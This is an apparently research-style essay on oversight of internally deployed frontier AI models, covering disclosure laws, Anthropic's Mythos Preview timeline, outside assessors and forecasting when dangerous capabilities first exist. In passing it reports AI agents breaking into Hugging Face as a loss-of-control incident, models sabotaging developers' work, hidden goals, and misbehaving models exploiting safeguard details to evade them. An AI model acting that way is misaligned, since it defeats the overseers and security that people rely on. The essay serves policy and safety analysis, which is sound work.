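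Periodic assessments also can't keep up with models that change continuously. Staff may fine-tune an internal model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools, or split it into several versions. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the company describes how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The EU Code requires an updated report after material changes in capability, such as those from extra tools or more computing, but the developer still judges whether a change is material.

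Suppose a company treats a five-point gain on a hacking test as material, and each week's training adds two points. If the company compares each version only with the previous week's, the model can gain 20 points in ten weeks without any change counting as material. If it instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the gain passes five points in the third week.

Regulators still rarely know which unreleased models a company has. Users, journalists and competitors can examine a model once it goes on sale, but regulators depend on the developer for information about an internal one. The federal bill's approach is circular, because officials can demand detailed information only from companies they already know to be covered. RAISE partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, though the register doesn't list their models. SB 53 has no register, but it protects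 certain employees who report risks, a protection Kwon and Casper did not find in RAISE.

Both state laws require summaries of internal risk but not the underlying test results, and neither gives regulators a way to check the summaries. Incident reports provide firmer facts, but too late to prevent the incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

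### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the market. Its rules for AI systems, which are models combined with tools and interfaces, also apply when a provider puts a system into service "for own use". Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally for real work, because companies connect them to tools and internal systems.

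The Act exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this protects work such as building a deliberately misbehaving model to study, but not using a model to speed up commercial AI development. Maheshwari and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the Act "arguably" covers internal use through several provisions, but less clearly than the state laws do. The Code supports their reading of the Act's purpose, since it defines use to include the developer's own use and asks developers to guard against insiders and against models that sabotage their work.

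Kwon and Casper also say that European regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of a company's procedures for an internal-only model, because the detailed Model Report is due when a model is placed on the market. But if Recital 97 means that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due for internal-only models too. A company could reasonably contest this, because a recital helps to interpret a law but doesn't create duties on its own. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, regulators can't rely on internal use to trigger the Model Report, which would give them the most information.

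### Three days in the history of Mythos Preview

Anthropic adopted its new policy and published a Risk Report on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff got Mythos Preview. The table compares that day with the announcement on 7 April and the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Other companies' rules did not bind Anthropic, so the relevant rules are its own policy and the laws.

| Rule | 24 February | 7 April | 9 June |
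|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | cover the model in a Risk Report if Anthropic determined that it could add significant risk | no requirement to withhold the model | cover Fable 5 in the next Risk Report |
| SB 53 | review risks and safeguards, if the use was "extensive" | publish a transparency report before partners got the model | publish one for the new models |
| RAISE | nothing, as it was not yet in force | nothing | nothing |
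| EU Act and Code | disputed | Model Report, if Anthropic supplied the model in the EU | Model Report |

There is little doubt that the public-facing duties applied on 9 June, but staff had been using a Mythos model for 105 days by then. The duties on 7 April are only slightly less certain. If the early customers whom Nolan reported in March counted as third parties under SB 53, the transparency report was due before the announcement.

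On 24 February, nearly everything depended on Anthropic's own judgement. The company later described the model as "widely used internally" in the later stages of its development, but it's unclear when that use began. SB 53's periodic summary might not have helped, because if Anthropic had sent one just before 24 February, the next would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after the public heard about the model.

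The Risk Report published that day did not discuss Mythos Preview. Under the new policy, a report covers an internal model when Anthropic determines that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. Critics later found the omission hard to reconcile with the special 24-hour review that Anthropic had just given Mythos Preview. They also asked whether the previous version of the policy would have allowed the internal release.

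Anthropic has a reasonable defence, since the added risk may not have been clear on the first day, and a company trying to avoid its own rule could have waited until the 25th. Anthropic gave staff the model on the day of the report, so it is unclear which came first. The company does not seem to have explained the timing publicly. It did publish a risk assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview, which Maheshwari and colleagues cite, but only after weeks of internal use.

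The policy's wording is a larger problem than the coincidence. Anthropic did not yet know how much risk the early versions posed, and its reporting rule applies only once it determines that a model could add significant risk. Its safeguards on biological weapons don't depend on such a determination, so a model whose risk is uncertain can get strong safeguards and still not be reported. OpenAI's policy would have been stricter about internal use in one respect, because it requires safeguards against misbehaviour before staff use a model at its High cyber level on a large scale, whatever the company decides to report.

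### Moving the trigger earlier

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that companies should have to report a new internal model to regulators if it is riskier than anything they have released. A model could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards (as helpful-only models do), or was trained in a way that makes hidden goals harder to rule out. If the new model undermines the company's previous safety case, the company would have 14 days to send an update. Otherwise it would report every three months.

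Under this rule, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The rule also covers gradual change, because many small modifications can together require a new safety case. It still relies on companies to judge their own models, but a regulator can check the comparison with a public model.

Kwon and Casper consider triggers based on what a system does, such as work the company depends on or access to sensitive infrastructure. These describe the danger well, but regulators would struggle to verify them. A limit on the total computing a company uses to run an unassessed model would be easier to check and harder to evade, though it could miss dangerous models that need little computing and catch harmless ones that need a lot. Oversight before sale has precedents in other industries. Nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and drug companies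 submit trial protocols before testing on people.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what a company should report in more detail. They would include a model that is also on public sale if staff use it for sensitive work such as training its successor. Developers would disclose:

- how the model compares with public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to running it;
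- which tasks it does, for how long it works without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews;
- which safeguards apply, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them;
- who has access, which uses are forbidden, and how the company responds to bad behaviour.

The best evidence that outside scrutiny would help is a practical test in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

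Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has risks. A report could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Details of safeguards could help a thief, a malicious employee or a misbehaving model get around them. Kwon and Casper add that information held by a government can leak.

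Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries, giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements, and releasing some facts after a delay. This answers most of the concern about competitors but not all of the concern about theft, because a regulator's files on every company's best models would be worth stealing. Companies may also dislike disclosure because a regulator could object to what it finds, though allowing such objections is partly the purpose of disclosure.

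A public notice about Mythos Preview on 24 February would have alerted thieves to a valuable target six weeks earlier. A confidential notice would have avoided most of that risk and still let a regulator ask about the 24-hour review, but it would not have helped software makers prepare.

OpenAI has begun giving outside assessors access before it releases a model. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR and Apollo Research, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which examine how models behave and what happens inside them. According to ITPro, they will get access to internal resources that can include training snapshots, source code and monitoring systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. With this access, assessors could find a problem while the model is still in training.

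Critics say the assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

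The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

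## Which date should a forecast predict?

Assessors with access to a company's training snapshots can report what its models can do today. A developer that needs a year or more to secure its weights also has to know what its models will be able to do later, and OpenAI's rules for Critical models can take effect on the basis of a forecast alone. The same forecast can be nearly right about one of the seven dates and months off on another, so forecasters have to say which date they are predicting.

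### Scoring one forecast against several dates

Suppose someone forecast in 2025 that on 1 May 2026 a model would, for the first time, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own. If the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff received in February already had this ability, the forecast was too late.

| Event that settles the question | Date | Error of the 1 May forecast |
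|---|---|---|
| staff start using Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 66 days too late |
| Anthropic announces the model | 7 April | 24 days too late |
| Anthropic puts Fable 5 on public sale | 9 June | 39 days too early |

Forecasting contests often score probabilities instead of dates. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance that the event would happen by 1 May scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if staff use or the announcement counts as the event, and 0.8² = 0.64 if public sale does. The first score is excellent, but the second is much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

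Anthropic knew the model had the hazardous capability some time before the announcement. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* quotes the company's statement that it had spent "the past few weeks" using the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system.

Public access is even harder to date. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June and switched it off three days later. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported its return on 1 July. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published during the suspension, described Mythos as still unreleased after four months. A judge could therefore have settled the question at 9 June or 1 July, or left it open. Fable 5's classifiers also blocked requests for exploits, so a judge who asked when the public could use the capability might have waited for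 GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If GLM-5.3 counts, the forecast was about 119 days too early.

### What real questions resolve on

The author of a forecasting question usually also writes the rules for settling it, and those rules determine which date people are predicting. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The last condition makes this a confirmation date. If companies became more secretive about their models, the correct forecast would move later even if AI improved just as fast. By contrast, Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) is worded as if it asks for an existence date. Only two people had answered it, so their median of November 2026 means little.

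Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have asked about ASL-3 in several ways. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

- Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* resolves on the day the first such model finished training, even if Anthropic reports it much later. This is close to an existence date, though an earlier snapshot may already have qualified.
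- Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* requires a public statement that "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" puts a system at that level, which makes it a question about confirmation.
- Another Manifold question, about dangerous ASL-3 models in 2024, excludes any model that had not reached at least a substantial group of outside testers, so it depends on limited access.

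Opus 4 was a poor fit for the first two questions. Anthropic's decision was precautionary, and the announcement question, read strictly, excludes that kind of hedging. The creator of the training question chose to use Opus 4 anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic knew when its training had ended, so the creator planned a poll to find a "best guess" and delayed it for about three months in case Anthropic reversed its provisional decision.

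The questions about the next level up are mostly about confirmation. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, which copies a Metaculus question, resolves "as reported by Anthropic". FutureSearch, a forecasting service, asks whether Anthropic will make an equivalent determination before 21 May 2027. That question resolves yes only if Anthropic formally and publicly states that a model crosses one of the next thresholds, or activates equivalent safeguards.

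Requiring the statement to be about a model already affects how a question would resolve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. The company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. So Anthropic has a confirmation date for a capability that, by its own account, none of its released models clearly has. A question about the company's announcement would resolve on 10 November, while one about the first qualifying model would stay open.

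The answers to some forecasting questions depend on what people do after they detect a capability. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. This could be because no model was dangerous, because the companies missed a dangerous capability, or because they detected one and did not pause.

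The nearest match to the operating-system question is Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability*, which resolves when an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, credits an AI agent with a discovery. This can happen well before a model can exploit flaws, since the question only requires finding one. Finders often wait for a fix before they publish, so the question may also resolve long after the discovery, and it won't resolve if an attacker keeps the flaw secret.

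### How release delays distort trend lines

Many forecasters extend the trend line on a chart of past progress. METR's chart of time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete half the time) and Epoch's chart of its capabilities index both plot each model at its release date. A line through those points shows when released models improved, which may differ from when developers first had the improvements.

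Suppose capability doubles every D months inside the leading developer, and a model finished in month t is released in month t + a + gt, where a is the initial delay and g is how much the delay grows each month. Two models one doubling apart are finished D months apart but released D(1 + g) months apart. A constant delay (g = 0) therefore shifts the trend later without changing its slope, while a growing delay makes progress judged by release dates look slower than it is.

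For example, if the delay grows from one month to four over two years, a model finished in month 0 comes out in month 1, and a model finished in month 24 comes out in month 28. Plotted by release date, 24 months of progress take 27 months, so the measured doubling time is 12.5% too long. A true doubling time of four months would appear as four and a half. If the delay shrank from four months to one instead, the same progress would take 21 months, and the measured doubling time would be 12.5% too short.

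GPT-4 and GPT-5, released about 29 months apart, may be a real case of the second kind. If OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release and GPT-5 for only one, they got the two models about 34 months apart, and a chart of release dates makes the doubling time over that period about 15% too short. But one month is a minimum for GPT-5, and if the staff had it for six months too, the release dates give the right doubling time.

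Even a constant delay matters to anyone who uses the chart to judge what exists today. If capability doubles every four months and companies release models four months after finishing them, the best model inside a company is twice as capable as the newest one on the chart. If a company never releases a model, a chart maker has to leave it out or use some other date.

### The biological-risk forecasts

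Experts who forecast dangerous capabilities have made errors much larger than a few months. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published what it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might help people use biological weapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people chosen for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

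FRI asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI gained particular abilities, and how it would change again if governments and companies took particular precautions. These are the median expert's answers:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
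| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| the same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the third row, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the precautions in the fourth row remove about nine-tenths of that. The precautions include keeping the weights of leading models closed, protecting the models against bypasses, and requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is for all the precautions together, so it doesn't show how much AI companies could reduce the risk without the DNA companies. All the figures are judgements about events with hardly any track record, so the differences between them are more informative than the figures themselves.

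According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the abstract of the full study, the median respondent expected AI to reach the level in the second row after 2030. FRI and the testing firm SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best of five teams of virologists by April 2025. The median forecast was roughly five years too late, possibly more, because o3 or an earlier model may have reached that level before anyone ran the test.

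Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they overestimated how much AI models would help novices in a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues later published. Novices with the models were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than those without them. Superforecasters' predictions were closer to the result than those of specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of an outbreak in 2028.

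The two errors concern different thresholds. People expected AI to pass a hard written test much later than it did, and to help beginners with lab work sooner than it did. A single question about when AI will become "dangerous in biology" would have combined these thresholds, and a forecaster could have looked well calibrated only because one error offset the other.

### Building a forecast from its parts

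METR has asked developers to forecast the capabilities of their models before training and not to develop models that their safeguards can't handle. That requires a forecast of the existence date. A forecast of public misuse can start from the same date and add the delays that follow it:

1. Forecast the existence date, E.
2. Estimate I, the time from then until release, and B, the time from release until someone finds a usable bypass.
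3. Estimate R, the time from E until an equally capable open-weight model is available.
4. For each combination of these values, take the earliest route, so that the public-misuse date is P = E + min(I + B, R).

Theft and an unsafeguarded release are two more routes, and a full forecast would include their dates in the same minimum. Published lags can help estimate R if the forecaster adds the time the first developer held its model before release.

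There is less evidence for B, which can be close to zero. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The participants were novices working on computer-based tasks, so the figure is better evidence about getting answers to single questions than about getting help with a whole weapon.

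In this example, which uses invented numbers, I is either two or four months, B is either one or six months, and R is either five or eight months. The three are independent, and each one's two values are equally likely. That gives eight equally likely cases. The last two columns of the table show how many months pass between the existence date and public misuse in each case.

| I + B | Earliest route if R = 5 | Earliest route if R = 8 |
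|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 5 | 8 |

A forecaster has to take the faster route in each case before averaging, which gives 5.25 months. Averaging each route first gives 6.5 months for release and bypass and 6.5 months for the open-weight model, so a forecaster who did this would conclude that the public has to wait 6.5 months. That is too long because when one route is slow, the other is often faster.

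If the capability will first exist in either six or ten months, with equal probability, some developer is certain to have it within a year, but the chance that the public can misuse it by then is only three in eight. Someone planning the security of model weights needs the first figure, while the second is more useful to the makers of the software under threat.

Rare routes mostly affect the early end of the forecast. If there is also a 4% chance that a stolen copy is circulating one month after the capability first exists, the average date of public misuse moves only about five days earlier, but the earliest possible date moves from month 9 to month 7.

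When each part has more possible values, a computer can draw one value from each distribution, find the earliest route, and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting distribution of dates gives the chance of public misuse by any deadline.

### Why the parts move together

The parts are almost certainly correlated, though the example treated them as independent. A hurried developer will tend to release early with weak safeguards, while a cautious one may take longer and build safeguards that are harder to bypass. If I and B are always both short or both long, release and bypass together take either three months or ten. The average interval falls from 5.25 months to 4.75, and the chance of a three-month interval doubles from 25% to 50%.

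The replication lag also depends on the other parts. Rivals can learn from a released model's answers, so an early release may lead to an earlier open-weight model. If a developer expects a rival to catch up soon, it has less reason to hold its own model back, and I gets shorter. Cheaper computing and better training methods can bring the existence date forward and also shorten the lag after it, so if the capability arrives surprisingly early, it may also spread surprisingly fast.

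A forecaster can allow for some of this by imagining a few situations, such as a close race or a cautious leader, and estimating all the parts for each one. The weights given to the situations will still be guesses, but so is the assumption that the parts are independent, which in this example makes the short intervals look too unlikely.

### Can anyone score a forecast of the existence date?

The main objection to this method is that outsiders can't see the existence date. If nobody can settle a question, nobody can tell good forecasters from bad ones, and forecasters get no feedback to help them improve. Everybody can check the dates of announcements and releases. On this view, it is better to forecast a slightly less relevant date and learn from the result.

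An exact date will rarely be available, but scoring a forecast often doesn't require one. Suppose the question was whether any model would have Mythos Preview's hacking ability by 1 April 2026. If the February version had it, the answer is yes, whether the ability first appeared in January or on 23 February. The answer would be uncertain only if the deadline fell within the period when the ability might have first appeared, such as on 10 February. A judge can also score forecasters on the probability they gave to the whole period. If a developer showed that a capability had appeared between two snapshots, a forecaster who had given that period 20% would deserve more credit than one who had given it 5%.

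Outsiders can sometimes supply the evidence. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before any Mythos-class model went on public sale. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and took over a whole simulated company network in three of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. A test like this gives a latest possible date for when the capability first appeared. The institute could run the test only because Anthropic gave it access, which a company can refuse to do.

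Testing after the deadline can also help establish whether a capability existed by then. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, people disagreed about what would show that the "technical capability" existed by the deadline. One commenter thought it fair to test a new model on the most recent contest, provided the model had not seen the questions. For a hazardous capability, the weights would also have to date from before the deadline, because otherwise the test would measure what a later model can do.

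Judges could also settle a question with their best guess, as the creator of the ASL-3 training question planned to. A poll can be wrong and comes late, but people with different views can at least argue over the same event. The company's own statement looks like a firmer basis, but the company chooses its thresholds, wording and timing.

It makes sense to publish both forecasts. People can check the confirmation forecast within a few weeks of the event, and the existence forecast is the one to use for protecting weights. If a forecaster states the expected gap between them, readers can later compare it with any dates that a developer discloses. Forecasts of release dates, published bypasses and open-weight launches can be scored as usual, so most of the rest of the method can be tested even when E can't.

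Some existence dates will never become public, because a company can keep a model secret. Under the rules of Manifold's training question, if Anthropic adopted a policy that would prevent it from disclosing that it had trained such a model, the question would resolve as "N/A" a year later, and no forecast would count.
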